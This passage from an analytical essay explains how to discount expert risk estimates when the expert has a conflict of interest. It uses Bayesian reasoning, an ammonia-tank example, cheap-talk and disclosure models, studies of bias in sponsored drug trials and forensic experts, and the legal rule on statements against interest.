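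A stake reduces the weight of an expert's word most when the expert is most accurate. If an engineer is right 99% of the time, her statement that a tank is safe has a likelihood ratio of 99 without a stake, but only about 9 if b, the chance that her stake decides her answer, is 0.1. However good her judgement, the ratio can't exceed 1/b, because at b = 0.1 she will call at least 10% of unsafe tanks safe. A resident who starts with a 10% estimate that the tank is unsafe and sets b at 0.1 therefore can't go below about 1.1% on her word alone. To reach 1 in 1,000, he would have to think b is tiny, or she would have to show him something he can check.

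The quantity b can also measure motivated reasoning, in which case it is the chance that the engineer would have concluded "safe" whatever the inspection found. Selection has a similar effect even if no individual is biased. Suppose five honest engineers, each right 80% of the time, judge the tank independently, and the company sends the town one who thinks it is safe, if any of them does. The company will find such an engineer almost always when the tank is safe and 67% of the time when it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is again about 1.5.

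If two engineers call the tank safe, the resident also has to ask whether the same stake could have fixed both answers. With b at 0.5 and stakes that act separately, he can multiply their ratios to get 2.25. If one instruction from management fixes both answers or neither, the joint ratio is about 1.6. If ten engineers under the same management all say "safe", the joint ratio drops to 1.1, which is lower than the ratio for a single engineer. Ten unbiased experts who are each right 80% of the time would all call a safe tank safe only about one time in nine, so the ten engineers' agreement is mostly evidence of the instruction.

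In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out a more general model of reports from unreliable sources. Landes and Osimani (2020) mention that researchers have since used it to model public debate over climate science.

### Correcting an estimate and giving it less weight

Engineers often give a number instead of a yes or no. A reader can correct the number by shifting it to undo the bias, or down-weight it by leaving it as it is and changing his own estimate less in response.

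Corrections are easiest to make in log-odds, which for a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes about −2.2 and 1% becomes about −4.6. Adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting probability. This suits biases in small probabilities better than adding percentage points, because two extra points would triple a 1% risk but hardly change a 50% one.

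Suppose an engineer reports a 1% chance of a leak, and the reader believes that estimates from people in her position are one unit of log-odds too low. He adds the unit back, raising the log-odds from −4.6 to −3.6, which is a probability of about 2.7%. If he is sure of the size of the bias, her estimate is as useful to him as an unbiased one, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is as useful as an accurate one to someone who knows the error.

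Usually he isn't sure. The bias may average one unit, but for this engineer it could be zero or three. We can write her report as the right answer plus a bias plus ordinary error. If the ordinary error has variance σ² and the reader's uncertainty about the bias has variance τ², he should subtract the average bias and then give the result a weight of

1 ÷ (σ² + τ²)

when he averages it with what he already believed. Uncertainty about the bias thus adds to the variance, and extra variance lowers the weight.

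For example, suppose the reader's initial estimate is 10%, with a variance of 1 in log-odds, and the engineer's ordinary error has the same variance. The table shows what his estimate should be after he hears hers of 1%.

| How the reader treats the 1% | Where he ends |
|---|---|
| As unbiased | 3.2% |
| As one unit too low, with certainty | 5.2% |
| As one unit too low on average, give or take one unit | 6.5% |
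| As one unit too low on average, give or take two units | 8.1% |

("Give or take" here means a standard deviation.)

Down-weighting an estimate without correcting it leaves some of the bias in. If the reader in the third row cut the weight but forgot to add the unit back, he would end at 4.8% instead of 6.5%, because the uncorrected number would still pull his estimate down. The difference may not matter much with one expert, but with twenty who share a bias, low weights don't help at all, because the experts' average will be very stable around the wrong number. Someone who corrects without down-weighting treats a guess about the size of the bias as if he had measured it.

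If you are unsure which way an estimate is biased, the average correction may be close to zero, and the only adjustment left is to give the estimate less weight. This seems to be the case when the head of a young AI company estimates the risk of extinction.

Correcting for bias can also mean that a reassuring estimate should raise the reader's own, which looks paradoxical. Suppose the reader had started at 2% and was sure of the one-unit bias. The engineer's 1% becomes 2.7% after correction, so it should move him up slightly, to about 2.3%. This is consistent with the rule that a discounted report gives no support to the opposite claim. If the right answer were 2%, he would have expected someone with her bias to say about 0.75%, so her 1% was a little worse than he had expected.

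These calculations require some idea of how large the bias is, which has to come from data. If a reader adds one unit of log-odds to every company estimate without such data, the size of that adjustment reflects only the reader's suspicion.

### Discounting a study that may also be better

People in medicine have long argued about whether to discount every conflicted source equally. In 2008, John Ioannidis, who studies how research goes wrong, suggested a "rational down-adjustment of effect sizes", mainly because early studies tend to exaggerate effects. In his book *Medical Nihilism* (2018), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued that people should have much less confidence in medical treatments than they do, partly because biases of this kind are so common.

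Fuller (2018), in *Meta-Research Evidence for Evaluating Therapies*, asks how facts about medical research in general can bear on a particular drug. He imagines a physician who reads a company-sponsored trial and becomes confident that a drug works. She then learns that sponsored trials are more likely than others to report good results. This is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable other evidence is. Fuller thinks she should become less confident that the drug works.

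One could object that a drug's effect on the body has nothing to do with statistics about the industry. Fuller agrees that the statistics leave unchanged how strongly a sound trial would support the drug. They change how sure the physician can be that she has a sound trial, and he puts the two together with a standard equation:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

Here H is the claim that the drug works and E is unbiased favourable evidence. For the tank, the equation gives the same result as the formula for b. If b is 0.5 and the engineer has called the tank safe, the chance that her stake fixed her answer is 57%, slightly more than before she spoke, because a fixed answer is always "safe". If her stake did fix it, the resident's estimate should stay at 10%, and if it didn't, his estimate should fall to 2.7%. Averaging the two with weights of 57% and 43% gives 6.9%.

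Many choices that bias a trial don't appear in the published report, so a physician who examines only the trial in front of her and ignores the class it belongs to can miss them. A systematic review of industry funding that Fuller cites found a bias that standard checks of study quality couldn't explain. Fuller accepts that the physician can ignore the class wherever examining the trial can settle the matter. Similarly, a resident who could test the welds himself wouldn't need b.

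Fuller has most trouble with the objection that the statistics, like the cancer-drug reports Goldman cites, have several possible explanations. If companies choose to test drugs that work, physicians have no reason to discount the results. Fuller finds it more plausible that sponsored trials overstate the benefits, because researchers have documented many of the ways this happens. Independent trials may instead understate the benefits, but he knows of no comparable evidence for that. A physician who gives some credence to each of the first two explanations should become less confident in the reported benefits, since the first gives her no reason to change her confidence and the second gives her reason to lower it, but Fuller doesn't say by how much.

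His averaging works only if no plausible explanation makes the sponsored trial more trustworthy. Casini and Landes (2024), in *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*, think there is one, since companies can afford larger and better-designed trials. They cite surveys that found industry-funded studies at least equal in quality to the rest, though a few surveys found them worse. A uniform discount would then penalise a well-designed study for belonging to a suspect group, which they regard as an injustice to the people who carried it out.

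The calculation starts from the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947: someone judging how probable a hypothesis is should take into account all the evidence she has. This rules out both discarding studies with conflicts of interest and using them while ignoring the conflict. Reviewers who want to rely only on the best evidence also have a practical problem, because companies sponsor most of the large late-stage trials that drug approval depends on.

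To show how all the evidence fits together, Casini and Landes draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows mark which facts directly affect the probability of others. Its main arrows are:

- truth of the hypothesis → reported result
- conflict of interest → reported result
- conflict of interest → study quality → reported result

A reader can't observe a conflict or a study's true quality directly, so the network uses for-profit funding as a sign of conflict and a score on a standard checklist as a sign of quality. The direct arrow from the conflict to the result represents everything the checklist misses, such as ghostwriting, fraud or reporting only favorable outcomes.

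They then use published surveys to set limits on the probabilities. A new treatment has between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of bringing a clinically significant benefit. At least 70% of studies have a conflict of interest. Half of the studies without a conflict are of high quality, compared with between 50% and 90% of those with one. A conflict makes a favourable result between 1.3 and 4 times as likely, depending on the survey.

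Casini and Landes calculate that better quality alone could raise favourable results by a factor of 1.8 at most, so a reader who accepts the higher figures in that last range has to accept some direct bias as well. Their assumptions seem to support the stronger conclusion that even the factor of 1.3 needs another explanation. In their model, nearly every treatment is useless and good studies produce fewer false positives than bad ones, so improving quality alone should make favourable results rarer.

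Casini and Landes prove that a favourable result from a conflicted study is stronger evidence than the same result from an unconflicted one when the conflicted study has the higher likelihood ratio. This requires the conflict to raise the rate of favourable results by a larger factor for treatments that work than for those that don't. This can happen in principle, and they conclude that a reader shouldn't assume in advance that a conflict weakens the evidence.

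With their own figures, though, the likelihood ratio would rarely rise. The overall increase, a factor of at least 1.3, averages the increases for working and useless treatments, so the ratio rises only if the increase for working treatments is above that average. If unconflicted trials already detect 80% of the treatments that work, conflicted trials would have to detect more than 104% of them, which is impossible. At the top of the range, where conflicts quadruple the rate of favourable results, unconflicted trials would have to miss more than three-quarters of working treatments. The network therefore mostly supports Fuller's conclusion that confidence should fall, and better explains why the fall should differ from study to study.

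However, the calculation assumes that companies are no better than anyone else at picking drugs to test, because the network has no arrow between the conflict and the truth of the hypothesis. If they do pick better drugs, some of the extra favourable results are correct. A sponsor's name should then raise the reader's credence in the hypothesis before he sees the result, as well as lower the weight he gives to that result.

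Casini and Landes also acknowledge that their model handles one study at a time and treats results only as favourable or not, whereas doctors need to know how large a benefit is. If the surveys give only wide ranges for the probabilities, a reader may be unable to tell whether the conflict of interest helped or hurt.

The double effect of a conflict also applies to the ammonia tank, because the engineer's job gives her both her stake and her access. Suppose her access makes her right 95% of the time when her stake doesn't interfere, while the academic, working from outside, is right 75% of the time. The academic's "safe" then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the engineer's has a higher ratio if b is below about 0.29. A resident who prefers the academic simply for being independent is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that b is above 0.29.

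### Experts who anticipate the discount

Unlike a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high, an engineer might change her estimate if she expects the town to correct for her bias. If she knows that the town will add one unit of log-odds, she can take off another unit before giving her estimate. If the town then adds two units, she can take off three. Advisers in the coin-jar experiment similarly exaggerated more once they had disclosed their conflict.

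Economists ask where this process could settle. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The message costs the sender nothing and the receiver can't check it, so economists call it cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel prove that when the two want somewhat different decisions, the sender never conveys an exact value in equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. She reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (The result stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, had to repair parts of the proof.)

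We can adapt a standard example from Sobel's lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2007), to the tank. Suppose the tank's true condition is a number from 0 (terrible) to 1 (perfect), with every value equally likely. The town wants to act on the true value, while the engineer wants the town to act as though the tank were 0.1 better than it is. Each loses more the further the decision is from what they want.

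If the town believed exact numbers, she would always add 0.1, so the town can't rely on them. It can rely on her if she uses only two words, "poor" when the condition is below 0.3 and "fine" when it is above. The town then acts on the middle of each range, 0.15 after "poor" and 0.65 after "fine". If the true value is exactly 0.3, she would like the town to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to prefer either word. If it is 0.2, she would like the town to act on 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "poor".

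In this example, each range is longer than the one below it by four times the difference between what the two sides want. A difference of 0.05 allows up to three ranges, and 0.01 allows up to seven. At 0.25 or more, only one range is possible, so the engineer's words carry no information. Because the ranges grow in the direction of her bias, "poor" covers less than a third of the scale and "fine" covers the rest. A listener dealing with the real engineer should therefore treat "1 in 1,000" as meaning something like "in the better part of the range", and shouldn't read much into the precision.

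The engineer in this example cares about the tank's condition as well as her job. If she wanted the town to keep the tank whatever its condition (the case where b is 1), she would send whichever message sounded best, and the town would learn nothing. Sobel notes that even when the two sides have enough in common to communicate, there is always another equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores her. Both sides do better on average with more ranges, but the basic model doesn't guarantee that they will reach an equilibrium that has them.

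The model assumes that the receiver knows the direction and size of the sender's bias, that both people reason through the whole problem correctly, and that the sender loses nothing by lying. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, however, most participants showed a limited aversion to lying. In Sobel's standard case, even a tiny loss from lying eliminates the babbling outcome whenever a more informative one exists. Chung and Harbaugh still conclude that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice.

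Cheap talk poorly describes an engineer who can show the town a scan of the welds. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which experts can withhold information but can't lie about it. In those models, an interested expert may reveal everything.

Suppose the scan grades the welds from A to D, and everyone knows that the engineer has the results. If the grade is A, she shows it. The town can then work out that an engineer who shows nothing has a B at best. An engineer with a B would rather prove it than have people suspect a C or a D, so she shows hers too. An engineer with a C shows hers for the same reason, so the town can conclude that an engineer who shows nothing has a D.

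Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, use a model of this kind to test the common belief that the truth comes out when interested parties compete. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want, one interested party may be enough to bring out the truth, even without competition. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough. For example, two companies that both own ammonia tanks may compete for customers, but neither gains by showing the town a bad scan.

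Competition helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If every fact about the tank helps either the company or a residents' group that wants the tank gone, one of them will have a reason to disclose it, and even a naive town may hear everything relevant. Milgrom and Roberts find that a decision-maker can need less prior knowledge and strategic skill, or none, when the parties are opposed in this way or when he is trying to promote their welfare. In other settings he needs both competition and a sophisticated scepticism. The residents' group would gladly publish a D, but it can't get the scan because the company has the only copy.

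Each kind of model partly applies to an estimate such as 1 in 1,000. The number itself is cheap talk, because no document can prove a probability, but the engineer can show the wall thickness, the scan and the maintenance logs behind it. The resident will therefore usually learn more by asking for those inputs than by estimating how much the engineer has shaded the number.

If an expert doesn't produce her evidence, how much a reader should infer from that depends on whether he knows the evidence exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses experts who may or may not have learned anything, and finds that they always hold some information back. For example, a seller who learns that his product is good announces it, while one who learns that it is bad keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell him from a seller whose tests were inconclusive.

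Suppose the resident starts at 10% again and thinks there is a 70% chance that the engineer has a scan that would settle the question. If the tank is dangerous, she will be silent whether or not she has a scan. If it is safe, she will be silent only when she has no scan, which is 30% of the time. Her silence should therefore raise his estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 27%. If he knew she had the scan, her silence should raise it to 100%. So if a town required the company to scan the welds every year, it would learn something even when the company refused to publish the result.

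## What measured bias says about the size of the discount

In the tank example, the resident had to guess b, the chance that the engineer's stake determines her answer. Nobody has measured b for engineers who inspect ammonia tanks. Researchers have come closer for drug companies, the tobacco industry and psychologists who testify in court, by comparing the conclusions of experts who have a stake with those of other experts on the same kind of question.

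### Sponsored drug studies

The most thorough comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Secondary accounts may quote an older edition; *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, for example, gives 1.24 from 48 papers. Sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with the studies' results, so some of the bias seems to enter when researchers write up their data.

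Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard quality checks, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments, so these checks can't explain the gap. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is getting the drug. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* (2014) argues more generally that trying to judge research without considering its funding will often be ineffective or impractical.

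The main weakness, which troubled Fuller, is that companies may mostly sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

To turn the ratio into a value of b, we also need to know how often independent studies are favourable. Suppose half of them are, so that 63.5% of sponsored studies are. If the stake fixes the result in a fraction b of sponsored studies and the rest turn out as independent studies do, then

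b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.635

and b is 0.27. If an engineer with that b called the tank safe, the resident's credence in danger would fall from 10% to 5.1%, compared with 2.7% for an unbiased engineer. If only 40% of independent studies were favourable, b would be 0.18. Both values treat the whole gap as bias, so they are too high if companies do pick better drugs.

### Studies that leave more room for interpretation

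Some kinds of study leave researchers many more choices than others. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 articles on industry money in medicine and sorted them by kind of study. Their odds ratios compare the odds of a favourable finding in sponsored and independent studies, where the odds are the chance of getting such a finding divided by the chance of not getting one.

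The table converts their figures into values of b, again assuming that half of independent studies are favourable. The last column gives the resident's credence that the tank is dangerous after an engineer with that b calls it safe.

| Kind of study | Odds ratio | Favourable if sponsored | Implied b | Credence in danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% | 0.12 | 3.8% |
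| Meta-analyses of earlier meta-analyses | 1.37 | 58% | 0.16 | 4.2% |
| Studies of a drug's cost-effectiveness | 2.09 | 68% | 0.35 | 5.8% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% | 0.91 | 9.5% |

The 1.26 for trials is an odds ratio, so it can't be compared directly with Lundh and colleagues' 1.27, which is a ratio of probabilities. If half of independent studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 1.26 means that 56% of sponsored studies are favourable, while a probability ratio of 1.27 means that 63.5% are. The two teams also selected their material differently. Barrios and colleagues counted statistically significant findings that benefited the sponsor and left out journals that ranked below the *British Medical Journal*.

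Barrios and colleagues suggest that trials show less bias because researchers have to register them in advance and follow accepted protocols. In an observational study, the researchers decide which patients to compare and which differences to adjust for, often after seeing the data. We can call the number of defensible choices an expert can make between the evidence and the conclusion analytic freedom. An odds ratio of 22.4 is so large that I expect further studies to lower it, but it makes sense that observational studies show more bias than trials.

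Review articles give authors especially wide discretion over which studies to discuss and how much weight to give each one. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined whether the conclusions of 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 were related to article quality, the authors' affiliations or other factors. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful.

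The 88 is almost certainly another odds ratio, because a ratio of probabilities could be that high only if at most about 1% of the independent reviews found passive smoking harmless. If 10% of them did, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that 91% of the industry-linked reviews did too. That is about nine times the share, and it would make b about 0.9.

Passive smoking does harm people, so we know the reviews that called it harmless were wrong, whereas the drug comparisons can't establish that a conclusion was wrong. Very few of the 106 reviews were systematic, so most authors could pick the studies that suited them. Three-quarters of the reviews didn't disclose their funding, so their readers had little chance to apply a discount. But the comparison can't show whether industry money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger.

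### Giving experts a stake at random

The same problem arises in court, where prosecutors look for experts who tend to see danger and defence lawyers look for experts who don't. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that studies of real cases show that experts favour the side that hired them, but that these studies can't explain why. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish this selection of experts from allegiance, in which experts come to favour whoever hired them.

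To isolate the effect of allegiance, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from their case files. The experts first had two days of training on two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires judgements such as whether the offender is superficially charming, while the Static-99R leaves less to the rater. A lawyer then spent 15 minutes with the experts, posing as a prosecutor to half and a defence attorney to the rest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* adds that he hinted at more paid work.

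Each expert met a randomly chosen lawyer, so experts already inclined to see danger were equally likely to end up on either side. If the side made no difference, the two groups should have given about the same average scores. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on the 40-point PCL-R. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary error would produce less than 3% of the time.

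The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, where it reached statistical significance in only one of four cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013). Analytic freedom therefore seems to matter here too, and companies' choices about what to study can't explain the result in this experiment.

The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The two sides' scores still overlapped a lot. On one offender, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34. The researchers found no trait that predicted which experts the lawyer would sway. The experts' opinions about who was susceptible didn't settle the question either,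 since those in public jobs blamed private practitioners and the experienced blamed the inexperienced. The engineer's twenty years of work on tanks therefore give the resident no good reason to exempt her from the discount.

Murrie and colleagues had no neutral group, so they measured the gap between the two sides, not how far either was from the truth. If allegiance shifted both sides equally, each was about 1.5 points from where a disinterested expert would have been. The researchers think the effect is stronger in real cases, where an expert may work with a lawyer for months and interview the offender personally. An employee also has more to lose than a $400 fee. Boden and Ozonoff (2007) observe in *Litigation-Generated Science* that a company scientist who testifies may be risking their livelihood. But allegiance doesn't always have an effect. In another experiment, summarised in Palo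 Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, it influenced only some of the experts' judgements about interviews with child victims.

Concern for their reputation may also bias experts. ACSOL's *Risk assessment tools plagued by 'authorship bias,' study finds* describes a meta-analysis of 104 samples in which the designers of risk-assessment tools reported about twice the predictive validity that independent researchers did. Part of the gap may instead arise because designers use their own tools more skilfully.

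### How much people discount

Barrios and colleagues also found that learning of a possible conflict of interest reduced readers' trust in research findings by 28% on average. They surveyed 1,500 members of the US public and two groups of academic economists, one of them made up of leaders in the profession. Participants read short descriptions of findings and rated how far they believed each one. The researchers then told them of a possible conflict of interest, which was varied at random, and asked how much it changed their trust.

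This figure understates what a conflict costs a paper, because readers who know nothing about an author already allow for the chance of a conflict. Barrios and colleagues therefore calculate a "CoI Discount", which compares a conflicted paper with an otherwise identical one that readers know to be free of conflict. If r is the measured fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted,

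CoI Discount = r ÷ (1 − λ(1 − r))

They set λ at 0.39, the share of papers with a potential conflict in the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2023. With r at 0.28, the discount is 39%, so a conflicted paper is worth 0.61 if an unconflicted one is worth 1. Since 39% of papers are worth 0.61 and the other 61% are worth 1, a paper of unknown status is worth about 0.85 on average. Falling from 0.85 to 0.61 is a loss of 28%, which is r.

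The discount varies a great deal with the kind of conflict:

| What the reader learns | CoI Discount |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data can review the paper before release | 58% |
| The author of a paper finding chief executives underpaid is seeking a seat on a company board | 47% |
| An interested company paid the author consulting fees | 41% |
| The author was a well-paid expert witness for a private defendant | 37% |
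| An interested company gave a research grant | 35% |
| The data are proprietary | 24% |
| The author was a paid expert witness for the US Department of Justice | 22% |
| The author is a party member and large political donor, and the result suits the party | 16–18% |
| The author has already written a book defending the same conclusion | 13% |

A $10,000 consulting fee reduced readers' trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by only 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results. But these figures measure only readers' beliefs about bias, which could be wrong.

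Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own specialism. When the author of a study on supermarket mergers had earned $400,000 as a private defendant's expert witness, economists who study such markets lowered their trust by 23% and financial economists by 39%. When the author of a study on a trading strategy had received $1 million in consulting fees, the financial economists lowered their trust by 15% and the market specialists by 36%. Like the forensic experts, economists seem to see bias more easily in other people. Another possible explanation is that insiders are less surprised by conflicts they know to be common, but then they should have trusted the findings less to begin with, and they didn't.

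The percentages are less reliable than they look. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others responded. Participants also chose phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers, counting "somewhat" as a 20% change in trust and "seriously" as a 50% change. A different conversion would alter the size of the discount, but not which conflicts worried people most.

Doctors also discount industry-funded trials. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked internists about drugs from trials of differing rigour and varied the funding disclosure. Barrios and colleagues report that the internists were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

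### Whether the discount matches the bias

To compare the measured bias with what people do, suppose independent studies of a set of drugs produce 100 favourable results, of which 60 are correct. On Lundh and colleagues' ratio, sponsored studies of the same drugs would produce 127 favourable results. If the sponsored studies detect at least as many of the drugs that work, at least 60 of the 127 are correct, or 47%. The chance that a favourable result is correct therefore falls from 60% to 47% at worst, a relative drop of 21%. This drop equals 1 − 1/1.27, so it is the same if we start from a number other than 60.

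So a CoI Discount above about 21% seems too large for the average sponsored drug study. In two scientific cases in the survey, a drug test and a chemical test, trust fell by 42% to 44%, more than for economics. The doctors in Kesselheim and colleagues' survey also look too suspicious, although their answers are harder to judge because a doctor who prescribes only when fairly sure that a drug works might switch to another drug after a small loss of confidence.

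Where researchers have more freedom, a larger discount can be reasonable. If half of independent studies are favourable, the odds ratio for observational studies would allow a discount of up to 48%. Barrios and colleagues also cite Fabo and colleagues (2021) on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to support the economy. All the papers by central-bank employees found a significant effect on output, compared with half of those by other economists. This difference would allow a discount of up to 50%.

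Barrios and colleagues use the central-bank papers to argue that their participants applied roughly the right discount. Their model predicts that trust should fall by 16%, close to the 14.5% in the most similar survey case. But they set the bias in the model at 0.5. In their equation, papers that always report a significant effect have a bias of 1, which raises the predicted fall to about 26%.

People who choose research for a living may discount less. Leuz and colleagues (2023) studied a programme that picks important new research for family doctors. Disclosing industry ties made a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to be chosen, which is within the 21% limit. Barrios and colleagues suspect that these figures understate the evaluators' distrust, because rejecting a powerful author's paper could bring retaliation.

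People are right to discount, and their average discount of 39% is plausible for some kinds of research. They seem to adjust it too little for how much freedom the researchers had, so they probably discount randomised trials too much and may discount looser studies too little.

### Carrying the numbers over to unprecedented risks

Each of these measurements needed something to compare the interested experts with. Lundh and colleagues had independent studies of similar products, Barnes and Bero had a question whose answer is now known, and Murrie and colleagues had two groups scoring the same files. For an unprecedented catastrophe, such as human extinction, there are no past outcomes to score estimates against and no large set of independent studies to compare them with. Comparisons can be missing even for more ordinary questions. When Boden and Ozonoff reviewed research done for lawsuits,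 they knew of no rigorous comparison of its quality with that of other research, although a federal judge had already called for treating it more strictly.

The direction of the bias is the safest finding to apply to other experts. Drug researchers, tobacco-funded reviewers and forensic experts all tended to favour the side that paid them. Readers can use this finding only if they know which answer an expert's stake favours.

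A stake should also have more influence on risk estimates when analysts have more freedom in their analysis, because this pattern appeared both in medicine and in the forensic experiment. Someone estimating the risk of extinction has to decide which past events are comparable, which routes to disaster to include and how to combine their probabilities. No protocol fixes these choices in advance. We should therefore expect a stake to influence such an estimate more than it would influence a randomised trial.

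The size of the bias is much harder to transfer. A ratio such as 1.27 describes how often studies favour a product, so it can't be applied directly to an estimate of 1%. The forensic effect is more useful because it compares the bias with the ordinary spread of opinion among experts. Suppose disinterested experts' estimates of some catastrophe have a standard deviation of 1.5 units of log-odds. Half of the gap of 0.85 standard deviations between prosecution and defence would then be about 0.64 units. Correcting an interested expert's estimate of 1% by that amount gives 1.9%. If a career biases an expert twice as much as a $400 fee and a short meeting, the corrected estimate is 3.5%.

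These are starting guesses, so a reader who uses one should also give the estimate less weight. The forensic experiment does not show that a stake shifts extinction estimates by the same fraction of the spread. The calculation also assumes that disinterested experts are right on average, and nobody can check that for an unprecedented event.

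## Estimates that go against the expert's own interest

So far, the engineer in the tank example has given the answer that protects her job. Suppose she instead says at the public meeting that the tank is dangerous. This is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the speaker if people believe it. Most people find such statements unusually convincing, and we can work out when they should by using the model built on b, the chance that a stake determines the expert's answer.

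### When an unwelcome answer keeps its full weight

Suppose again that the engineer is right 80% of the time when her stake doesn't fix her answer, and that the stake can only ever make her say "safe". She can then say "dangerous" only if the stake has left her free to judge, which has a probability of 1 − b whatever the state of the tank. The likelihood ratio of "dangerous" is therefore

0.8(1 − b) ÷ 0.2(1 − b) = 4

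and b cancels out. Her warning takes a resident who started at 10% up to 31%, just as an independent inspector's would. Pressure from her employer makes such warnings rarer but doesn't weaken the ones she gives.

Pressure doesn't strengthen warnings in this model either, although people often trust a warning more when the expert risks more by giving it. The personal risk adds weight only if it changes what she is willing to warn about. Suppose inspections find a strong sign of trouble in 40% of dangerous tanks and 2% of safe ones, and only a weak sign in another 40% of dangerous tanks and 18% of safe ones. An engineer with nothing to lose warns about both signs, so her warning has a ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4. An engineer who expects to lose her job might warn only about the strong sign. Her warning then has a ratio of 40 ÷ 2, or 20, and raises the resident's credence in danger to 69%. Her reassurance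 is weaker evidence, because she also gives it when she has seen a weak sign. It lowers his credence only to 6.4%, compared with 2.7% for reassurance from an engineer who warns about both signs.

The engineer might also have a second stake that nobody at the meeting knows about, such as a job offer from a firm that dismantles tanks. Suppose there is a 30% chance that her current job makes her say "safe" regardless of the evidence, a 30% chance that the hidden offer makes her say "dangerous" regardless, and a 40% chance that she judges freely. The probability that she calls a dangerous tank dangerous is then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.62, and the probability that she calls a safe tank dangerous is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.38. The ratio of the two falls to about 1.6.

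| Chance her job fixes "safe" | Chance a hidden stake fixes "dangerous" | Likelihood ratio of "dangerous" | Credence in danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything below 1 | 0 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 14% |

In the last row, her job almost always determines her answer. She hardly ever gives an honest warning, so even if the chance of a hidden stake is only 5%, a large share of the warnings the town hears will come from that stake. When an expert seems to have more to lose, a listener should look more carefully for something she might gain.

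### How American courts treat such statements

In US federal courts, a witness usually can't repeat what someone said outside court as proof that it was true, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest. The speaker must be unavailable, for example because she has died or refuses to testify. The statement must also have been so contrary to her financial or property interests when she made it, or so likely to expose her to legal liability, that a reasonable person in her position would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a statement that would incriminate the speaker also needs corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy.

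The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car Reginald Harris was driving. Harris told an investigator that he was carrying it for Fredel Williamson, and later refused to testify. He had admitted a serious crime, but naming Williamson as the owner might have helped him by making his own role look smaller. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that are themselves against the speaker's interest, not everything said in the same conversation.

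A reader can use this method of judging each claim in a statement separately. Suppose the engineer says that the tank is dangerous and that she warned her manager about it years ago. She may lose her job over the first claim, but the second protects her reputation, so the reader should discount it as usual.

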